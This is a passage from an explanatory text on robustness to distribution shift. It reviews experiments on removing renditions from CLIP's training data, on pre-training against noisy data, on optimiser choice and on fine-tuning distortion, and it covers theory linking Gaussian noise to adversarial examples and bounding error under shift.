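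They also noted that although pruning might delete the sketches of dogs that resemble those in the test, it leaves sketches of cats and many other things. They didn't claim to have removed all sketches, partly because it's hard to say what counts as one. A tattoo on an arm, for example, is a drawing within a photograph.

### Removing all the sketches and paintings

The same five researchers and two colleagues addressed that problem in the later study. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept the fine texture of real surfaces. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority view matched the original label for 93%. The team trained classifiers on most of these labels and set thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures the classifiers selected were of the right kind.

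The strict classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the pruned set from 2023, or about 12 million pictures, were renditions. They detected about 16 million before pruning, so roughly three quarters of the clear renditions remained.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then built LAION-Natural, which contains only the 57 million pictures that the classifier labelled natural with high confidence. They trained CLIP on it and compared the result with CLIP trained on 57 million random pictures from the same version of LAION. They also made two mixed sets of the same size, replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions in one and 16 million in the other.

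The test sets needed cleaning too. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, only 859 were clear renditions. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned versions of five natural tests and seven rendition tests. Some of these tests come from DomainNet, a collection of pictures of the same object classes in several styles.

| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
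|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random web sample | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural pictures with 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Natural pictures with 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on sketches, paintings and other renditions when its training data contained none. It did slightly better on natural pictures, so it wasn't a worse model overall. The gap was about the same with 16, 30 and 45 million training pictures, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models. But OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, about seven times as many as the largest set here.

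Unlike LAION-Natural, the random sample also contains ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with large drawn elements. The mixed sets contain only clear natural pictures and clear renditions, and training on them restored all the lost accuracy, so renditions are enough to explain the gap. Ambiguous pictures probably help as well, because the models trained on the random sample and on the first mixed set were almost equally accurate on renditions, even though renditions made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample and 23% of the mixed set.

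The team didn't control which objects appear in each set. If LAION's pictures of some animal are mostly cartoons, removing renditions also removes most examples of the animal. The good results on natural tests suggest this wasn't a large problem overall.

### How the two results fit together

Deleting the training pictures closest to the test pictures lowers CLIP's scores by only a few points, as measured in the earlier experiment. But the later experiment overturns the conclusion that CLIP's remaining lead on sketches came from generally better features, because most of that lead depended on the millions of other renditions in the training data. Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs to have seen many sketches, though these don't have to be much like the ones in the test.

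A model might still generalise usefully by learning from photographs what a kettle looks like, learning from sketches of other objects how drawings simplify things, and combining the two to recognise a drawn kettle. The 2023 paper raised this as an open question. Neither experiment settles it, because the pruned set could still contain sketches of every class. A direct test would remove all the sketches of some classes and keep those of the others.

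The model trained on natural pictures was right on 17.81% of the cleaned renditions, while random guessing would give less than 1%. A small part of that accuracy could come from stray renditions, since up to about a million of the model's 57 million training pictures may have been misclassified. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unseen kinds of picture, if they mean that nothing carries over. But networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs can also recognise some sketches, and the model's effective robustness on renditions was much closer to theirs than to that of ordinary CLIP models.

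The result also applies only to renditions. Removing them from the training data hardly changed effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist almost entirely of photographs. CLIP's robustness to unusual viewpoints and backgrounds must come from the photographs or from something else in its training. Domain contamination could explain this too, since the web has many photographs taken from odd angles, but these are harder to filter out than sketches.

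A shop that wants a model to recognise drawings of its products should therefore check whether the training data included drawings, because even a huge number of photographs may not make up for their absence.

### Mixing kinds of data

The next practical question is how many renditions to include. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the total number of pictures fixed and varied the proportions. They plotted accuracy on natural pictures, a, against accuracy on renditions, b, and looked for the mixture furthest from zero, which means the largest value of

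√(a² + b²)

In the best mixtures, 25% to 50% of the pictures were renditions and the rest were natural, compared with a much smaller share of renditions in the random web sample. The range was similar for datasets of different sizes, although the team had only 16 million renditions and so couldn't fully test larger mixtures.

This formula gives both kinds of picture equal weight. In the table, going from no renditions to 16 million lowered accuracy on natural pictures by 1.1 points and raised it on renditions by 24.3. A shop that receives even a few drawings would probably benefit from that change, but one that receives only photographs would not.

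In a second experiment, the team added renditions to a fixed set of natural pictures, so the dataset grew. Models trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Training on natural pictures evidently helps with renditions too, but adding a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures. The added renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural pictures, though this benefit soon levelled off.

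Pooling data can also dilute robustness. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary of 2022 work by Nguyen and colleagues, a model trained on two combined sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. To use invented figures, if one source gives 20 points of effective robustness on sketches and another gives 4, a model trained on both might have 12, even though it was trained on more pictures than either single-source model.

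A model's effective robustness can fall even as it makes fewer mistakes on the shifted pictures. Extra photographs can raise accuracy on both photographs and sketches, but raise it more on photographs, which moves the model closer to the ImageNet line.

Choosing pictures carefully can also make up for having fewer of them. In the pruning study, the team selected the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six ImageNet tests, and CLIP trained on them roughly matched CLIP trained on twice as many. Because the team chose the pictures for their similarity to those tests, the selection might do worse on other tasks.

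### Noise in the training data

The image experiments varied the kinds of good data a model learns from. Web data also contains junk, such as repeated menus, broken formatting and meaningless fragments. Unlike noise in the input at the time of use, junk in the training data can make a model worse even at reading clean text.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tested a short preparatory stage that comes before ordinary pre-training. In this stage, a language model learns to predict artificial sequences of tokens that mean nothing but do follow hidden rules. The sequences come from 1,000 small recurrent networks, which produce one token at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Their weights are random and never change. For a generator with hidden state h_t and previous token x_{t−1},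 written as a vector e(x_{t−1}) with a single 1 in it, each step is

h_t = A·e(x_{t−1}) + W·h_{t−1} + b

x_t ~ softmax(C·h_t + d)

The second line means that the generator draws the next token at random from the softmax probabilities. Each token therefore depends partly on all the earlier ones, so the sequence has structure that can be learned even though it looks like nonsense.

After this stage, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text in which they had replaced some of the passages with random tokens. They then measured its loss on clean text. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better.

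With models of 160 million parameters, the preparatory stage lowered the final loss at every noise level, and the benefit grew as the noise increased. Preparing the model with independent random tokens made almost no difference, so extra training steps alone don't explain the gain. Preparing it with sequences of matching brackets helped a little. The method also worked when the researchers shuffled tokens or damaged parts of a passage, and on naturally noisy web text.

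For a 1-billion-parameter model, the preparatory stage used only 65 million tokens and lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15, which is a reduction of about 10% to 14% in perplexity. With 15% noise, the prepared model needed 49% fewer tokens of web text to reach the same loss as an unprepared one. Training the model first on a similar amount of extra clean text had only a marginal effect.

The smaller models also improved when their web text had no added noise, so the gain isn't purely resistance to noise. For the larger model, the improvement stayed within a narrow range across the noise levels tested, which suggests that much of it is a general head start in training. The method gave little benefit with one or ten generators and almost none with very large generators, perhaps because the very large generators produced sequences that were too hard to learn.

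To find the reason, Guo and colleagues examined the models' attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Both kinds of model began noisy training with similar attention to random tokens, but the prepared models gradually learned to rely less on random tokens when predicting other random tokens. Artificial sequences that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples gave almost none of the benefit, so longer-range structure seems to matter.

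None of these tests measured how the models handle users' typing errors, so we can't tell from them whether a model that learned well from messy text would handle misspelt questions better.

### The training algorithm and noise at the time of use

Two models can also learn from identical data and still differ in how they handle corrupted inputs. An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of errors into changes to a network's weights. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared three optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the direction that most quickly raises or lowers the error. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. Muon treats the gradients of a whole layer as one matrix M, which it splits into perpendicular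 directions:

M = UΣVᵀ

The diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update, so a direction with strength 1 gets as large a step as one with strength 10.

The researchers trained two image networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and tested them on ImageNet-C. They also trained two GPT-2 language models on web text and tested them on text with added, dropped, swapped and mistyped letters. They used the same data, network and length of training for each optimiser, but tuned the learning rate separately for each one.

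| Network | Parameters | Measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Perplexity on text with typos | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million | Perplexity on text with typos | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

Muon had the best average in all four cases, but the gains were modest. On ResNet-18 it beat SGD by 0.3 points, and SGD did slightly better on blur and digital corruptions. For the language models, Muon lowered perplexity by about 5%. The GPT-2 Medium result comes from a single run of each optimiser, while the others are averages over three runs.

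These scores also don't separate robustness from general quality. Muon usually learns faster than Adam, so after equal training its models may be better at everything, including corrupted inputs. Subtracting the loss on clean inputs, as ImageNet-C's relative score does, would help separate the two. The perplexity test also rewards a model for predicting the misspelt text itself, which is a different skill from working out what a user meant.

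Ruan and colleagues give a mathematical reason why Muon might help at equal training loss. In their simplified problem, classes belong to groups, as breeds belong to dogs. Each input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b that is specific to its class, with a no larger than b. There are n classes in each group. A one-layer classifier then learns to separate groups more strongly than classes within a group, by a factor of

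√(1 + a²n/b²) with Muon, and 1 + an/b with Adam

If a equals b and a group has 100 classes, the factors are about 10 and 101. Adam's classifier separates dogs from vehicles much more strongly than it separates one dog breed from another. The researchers prove that, at the same training loss, the smaller factor gives a larger average margin, which is the gap between the score of the right class and the highest score among the wrong ones. With a larger margin, noise has to change the scores more before the answer changes.

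The proof covers simplified versions of the optimisers and very large numbers of classes, but not corrupted inputs. In the real ViT-S networks, the average margin at the last layer was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD, the same ranking as their accuracy on ImageNet-C. That agrees with the explanation, but a generally better network would also tend to have larger margins.

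## Mathematical models of noise, shift and pre-training

A wide margin protects a classifier from noise only while the noise is small compared with the margin. A linear classifier shows how quickly this protection runs out. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes according to the sign of the total, w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where this total is zero, and the distance from a picture x to the boundary is

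d = |w·x + b| / |w|

Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many values the picture has. A picture that the classifier gets right without noise therefore ends up on the wrong side with probability

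Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Noise s, as a multiple of the distance d | Pictures misclassified (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 30.9 |

Errors are very rare until the noise reaches about a third of the distance to the boundary, and then they rise quickly. A developer who tested only at a noise level of 0.3 would find about 4 errors in 10,000 pictures. They could not tell from that result that the classifier gets nearly 1 in 6 wrong when the noise is a little over three times as strong.

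Real networks can lose accuracy even faster. With a single flat boundary, making the noise 50% stronger can raise an error rate of 2.6% to at most 9.8%, but ResNet-50's error on noisy digits rose from 2.6% to 45.2% over the same increase. A digit can be mistaken for any of nine others, yet nine equally close boundaries in unrelated directions would still raise the error to only about 26%. The rest of the rise may come from noise disrupting the network's features, which a linear classifier doesn't have.

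### Random noise and worst-case changes

A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or n = 150,528 values. The noise vector has a length of about s√n, or 388s, but its component towards or away from the boundary is only about s. Random noise must therefore be about 388 times as long as the distance d to the boundary to cause errors in 15.9% of cases, whereas an attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change of length d.

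*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that this ratio grows as √n. It also studied attacks that can combine only m randomly chosen directions, for which the shortest successful change is about √(n/m) times as long as d. With 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10. A disturbance can therefore be mostly random and still do far more harm than pure noise of the same length.

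Blur and compression aren't random in this sense, because the change they make depends on the picture, so the formula for Gaussian noise is of little use for describing them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network they had trained on noisy pictures. At ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when software added the noise directly but 10% accurate on the published copies of the same test, which are compressed JPEG files, although the two versions are hard to tell apart by eye.

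The main result of Ford and colleagues links noise to attacks by turning the formula around. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of a picture's noisy copies wrong, its nearest error is at distance

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.1 to each value typically moves the picture a distance of about 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, there must be an error within about 0.23 of the original, which is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

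The team checked this on deep networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then ran an attack to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, so ordinary errors in noise are enough to explain why tiny successful attacks exist. But the prediction can be well off for a single picture. For a photograph of a panda, the formula put the nearest picture that the network would call a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

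A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For μ = 1%, that distance is 2.33s. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. Protecting noisy pictures against small attacks therefore requires removing nearly all the errors that noise alone causes.

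### A bound on the error after a shift

These formulas need a precise description of the disturbance, which a shop with a new camera doesn't have. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that works for any shift. Let S be the old pictures, T the new ones, and H the set of classifiers that the training method could produce. For every classifier h in H,

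ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · D(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of h on the new and old pictures.
- D(S, T) measures how different the two sets of pictures look to classifiers in H. For each pair of classifiers, compare how often the two disagree on S and on T. D is twice the largest difference.
- λ is the lowest total error, on S plus T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large if the right labels have changed so much that no classifier suits both cameras.

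The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves λ. On the new pictures, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of D, they disagree on the new pictures at most ½D more often than on the old ones. On the old pictures, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the shop's program gets 5% of old pictures wrong and λ is 4%. Suppose also that the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between old and new pictures disagrees on 10% of the old ones and 40% of the new ones. Then ½D is 30%, and the error on new pictures is at most 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%, though the actual error could easily be 8%.

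The bound is usually too loose to predict the actual error rate, mainly because D covers every pair of classifiers in H, including ones nobody would use. Suppose the new camera gives every picture a slight yellow tint. If H contains two classifiers that disagree only about yellowish pictures, D reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the tint has no effect on the shop's own program. Calculating D exactly is also impractical for neural networks, and nobody can measure λ without labels for the new pictures.

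Estimating D from a sample adds another term. With m unlabelled pictures from each camera, it is

4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear probe on 512 features, v is 513, and for a whole network it is far larger. With 100,000 pictures from each camera and δ = 5%, this term alone is 1.4, or 140%, for the probe.

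Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four later bounds for networks that classified digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 100% in their usual form, but some became tight when they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the analysis. The tightest bound they could estimate assumes that every input possible after the shift was also possible before it.

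A more practical approach considers only the classifier in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the critic still rarely disagrees on new inputs, the classifier's error on them is probably low. This assumes that, from old inputs to new, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Excluding training methods designed to make old and new inputs look alike, for which the assumption is doubtful, the resulting upper bound on the error held for 98.9% of the shifts they tested and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. A popular estimate based on confidence was off by only 6.7 points on average,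 but it understated the error for 70% of shifts. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the bound by no longer training the critic to disagree on new inputs that resemble old ones.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training objective removes the term for error on the old data from the general bound, leaving a measure of divergence, a small remainder and λ. But λ is unavoidable in the worst case, and the user can't observe it, so a guarantee still depends on an unknown quantity.

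None of these terms refers to the pre-training data, so the bound can't show when pre-training should help. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) calls existing theory of this kind insufficient for analysing the error of pre-trained models.

### What fine-tuning keeps from pre-training

To address this question, Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided shifts into two kinds. Under an in-support shift, every new input could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, and only the frequencies change. For example, most cats in the fine-tuning pictures are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, but the reverse is true in the new pictures. Under an out-of-support shift, some inputs are of a new kind, such as night-time photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones.

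Out-of-support shifts are also a problem for the older theory, because P(Y|X) in the training data has no clear meaning for an input that never occurs there. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives this as a basic reason why existing bounds are loose and impossible to estimate.

The theorem that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved concerns a linear classifier that gradient descent trains with the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)) over the fine-tuning data, where the label y is 1 or −1. It assumes that the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the full input space, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, the weights then converge to

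ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. The vector w* lies in W and depends only on the fine-tuning data.

This is because each training step adds a combination of the fine-tuning inputs to the weights. These inputs all lie in W, so no step can change the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Within W, the loss has exactly one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point.

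A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let x₁ be 1 if an object is on a stove and −1 if it is on a worktop, and let x₂ be 1 at night and 0 by day. The shop fine-tunes only on daytime pictures, half of them kettles (y = 1) and half toasters (y = −1). Nine in ten kettles are on stoves and nine in ten toasters are on worktops. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives an object on a stove a 90% probability of being a kettle, which requires w₁ = ln 9, or about 2.2. Fine-tuning doesn't change w₂ because x₂ is 0 in every training picture.

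| | Random start | Pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | (0.5, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Weights after fine-tuning | (2.2, 3) | (2.2, 0) |
| Accuracy by day, usual positions | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy by day, positions swapped | 10% | 10% |
| Score for a toaster on a worktop at night | 0.8, so "kettle" | −2.2, so "toaster" |

Swapping the positions is an in-support shift, since the fine-tuning data contained a few kettles on worktops and toasters on stoves. Both classifiers do equally badly under this shift, because the fine-tuning data alone determined w₁. They perform differently on night-time images, because fine-tuning left w₂ at its starting value. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training can help with new kinds of input but not with biased fine-tuning data.

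The theorem doesn't guarantee that pre-training helps with new inputs. If pre-training had set w₂ to 4, the night-time toaster would get a score of 1.8 and the pre-trained classifier would be more confidently wrong than the random one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case from Salman and colleagues, in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture. Tennis balls are an ImageNet class but not a CIFAR-10 class, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was largely unaffected by them.

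### Testing the rule on real networks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first made four artificial shifts from ImageNet. They fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The last column gives the pre-trained models' effective robustness relative to that network.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Kind of shift | Effective robustness |
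|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour tint that matches the class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Near zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes common, 500 rare | The reverse | In-support | Near zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The results match the rule, with one exception. Pre-training helped somewhat when 90% rather than 50% of the training pictures had the misleading tint. Pictures with other tints were then so rare that they were almost a new kind of input, and the pre-trained models may have learned more from the few examples. In practice, the boundary between the two kinds of shift is therefore gradual.

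Natural test sets usually mix both kinds, so the team split three of them. For each one, they trained a classifier to tell its pictures from ImageNet's, and used the calibrated probabilities to estimate how likely each picture was to come from either source. A picture went into the out-of-support part if it was less than a fifth as likely to come from ImageNet as from the new set.

| Test set | In-support pictures | Out-of-support pictures |
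|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On the sketches and renditions, 55 pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support part than on the in-support part. The difference shrank but remained large when the team gave more weight to out-of-support pictures that were about as hard as the in-support ones. The in-support result for sketches is imprecise because each model's accuracy on those 162 pictures has a margin of error of up to 7.7 points. Averaging over the 55 models doesn't remove this uncertainty, since all were tested on the same pictures.

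"New" here means new to the fine-tuning data. Many of these models were pre-trained on web data that included sketches, so their advantage may come largely from familiarity, as the experiments that removed renditions from CLIP's training data suggest. The theorem can't be used to test this explanation, because it shows only that the starting weights matter, not how they became useful.

ImageNetV2 fits the rule less well. The splitting method put most of its pictures in the out-of-support part, yet pre-training hardly helped on either part. The highest effective robustness of any of the 55 models on the whole test was 1.80%, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the new pictures are simply harder, in which case pre-training has little to fix. That agrees with Recht and colleagues' findings, but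 it also means that pre-training can fail to help even when a shift counts as out-of-support.

The 1.80% is consistent with zero-shot CLIP's much larger effective robustness on ImageNetV2, because all 55 models were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP is never fitted to ImageNet's training pictures, so it can't pick up their biases. In the theorem's terms, its weights keep their starting values in every direction.

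### Small, unbiased datasets

If pre-training can supply the variety, the fine-tuning data mainly need to be free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to tell blond hair from other colours in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are, so a model can use gender as a clue and fail on blond men.

The team took 32 photographs of women and used image-editing software to make a copy of each with the other hair colour. In the resulting 64 pictures, gender, age and hairstyle do not predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on them was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, measured by accuracy on the worst of four groups (blond and non-blond women and men). It also kept high overall accuracy, although it had seen no men during fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on unbiased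 pictures needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

Getting this result took slightly more effort than training on 64 pictures, because the team chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 pictures. A developer with only 64 pictures would have to borrow settings from elsewhere.

When developers can't remove a bias from the data, they can combine pre-training with a method that corrects for it. One experiment with satellite images from later years than the training data used pre-training to handle the change over time and reweighted the last layer's training data so that each region counted equally. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

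Work on language models partly supports the rule. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can't separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it in the data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading clues in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They found that models often, but not always, did worse at 90%.

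### Where linear theory stops applying

The theorem's assumptions rarely hold exactly for deep networks. ImageNet has far more training pictures than each picture has values, so the pictures almost certainly vary in every direction of pixel space. No part of the starting weights would then be perpendicular to the data, and a linear classifier on raw pixels would keep nothing from those weights. The theorem is therefore best applied to a network's internal features, some of which may hardly vary in the fine-tuning data.

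The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum, which it lacks if a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. The part of the weights within W then grows without limit, so the perpendicular part, left over from pre-training, matters less and less. The theorem also fails under other common training choices. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually erases the perpendicular part. Adam's steps can point outside W because their size differs from weight to weight.

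Stopping early has the opposite effect, because the weights within W haven't yet reached w*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned CLIP with a very low learning rate or for only a few passes. The model kept some effective robustness, even against the misleading tint, but was less accurate on the original and the shifted pictures.

Theorists can extend linear results to deep networks if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The output for an input x is then roughly

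f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

which is linear in the weights w, although the network is still a complicated function of x. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) relies critically on this approximation. It fails when fine-tuning moves the weights far enough to change the features themselves, and such changes can distort features that worked well on unfamiliar inputs.

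The results on noise depend instead on how flat the decision boundary is. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues allows the boundary to curve, but for random noise on a full-sized ImageNet image, its radius of curvature must be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Their estimates were still accurate for real networks, so the formula seems to hold far beyond the conditions under which anyone has proved it.

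Exact results exist only for very small models. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives explicit formulas for a single-layer transformer's error on shifted data and for how much it forgets during fine-tuning.

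## Fine-tuning experiments: how robustness is lost and kept

Fine-tuning CLIP on a shop's product pictures can make it worse at recognizing drawings, objects seen from odd angles, and other kinds of images missing from those pictures. Researchers have measured this loss, traced part of it to changes in the network's features, and found several ways to limit it with little extra computation.

### How robustness fades during training

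Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned some networks on ImageNet after pre-training on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, and others on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on ImageNet. Effective robustness rose until partway through training and then shrank. It had disappeared on ImageNetV2 by the end, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

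Meanwhile, accuracy on the shifted pictures kept rising, but more slowly than expected from the networks' ordinary accuracy. Stopping at the peak would therefore leave accuracy lower on both ordinary and shifted pictures, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found with CLIP.

Forgetting the old task doesn't seem to explain the loss of robustness, since preventing it didn't help. An earlier version of the paper, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), describes a ResNet-18 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

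### How a new output layer distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a different mechanism. To fine-tune a network on new classes, developers usually add an output layer with random weights on top of the pre-trained features. Its first predictions are poor, and training reduces the large errors by changing the output layer and the features together. The features change much more for inputs like the training data than for others. The output layer ends up fitted to the changed features, so its predictions are worse for inputs whose features changed little.

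An invented network with one feature shows the effect. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ is the feature and v is the output weight. Pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so setting v to 2 is enough. Suppose v starts at 0.5 and x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example.

With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.75, and training ends when v·b₁ = 2, so b₁ ≈ 1.55 and v ≈ 1.29. Training doesn't change b₂ because x₂ is always 0.

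| | b₁ | b₂ | v | Answer when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Answer when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.55 | 1 | 1.29 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data by raising both b₁ and v, so v stays below 2 and the model gives the wrong answer for the new kind of input. The linear probe can only change v, and gives the right answer for both kinds of input. In the one-layer classifier that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed, weights that the training data can't affect keep their pre-trained values. With two layers, b₂ also keeps its value, but v, which multiplies it, has changed to suit b₁.

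Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks that predict a number and train with squared error and vanishingly small steps. They assume that the training inputs leave some directions unexplored, that the shifted inputs include those directions, and that the pre-trained features partly depend on them. The error on shifted inputs then has a lower limit that holds at every moment of fine-tuning. This limit rises with the mismatch φ between the starting output weights v₀ and the ideal ones v*, where

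φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|

and it falls as the pre-trained features get worse. If the features are perfect, a linear probe has no error on shifted inputs, while full fine-tuning from a random output layer always has some, however early it stops. If the features are poor, the limit can drop below zero, and the theorem then gives no reason to prefer a linear probe.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise 17 kinds of animal and measured how far its features moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for new ones. The features of new species moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less. In the linear theory, they would not move at all in unexplored directions.

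### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on ten shifts. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pre-training for the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted data.

| Training data | Shifted test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another collection with similar classes | 82.4 | 85.1 |
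| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close remake | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 (broad classes such as fruit) | Other members of the same classes | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 (kinds of animal) | Other species of the same kinds | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
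| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
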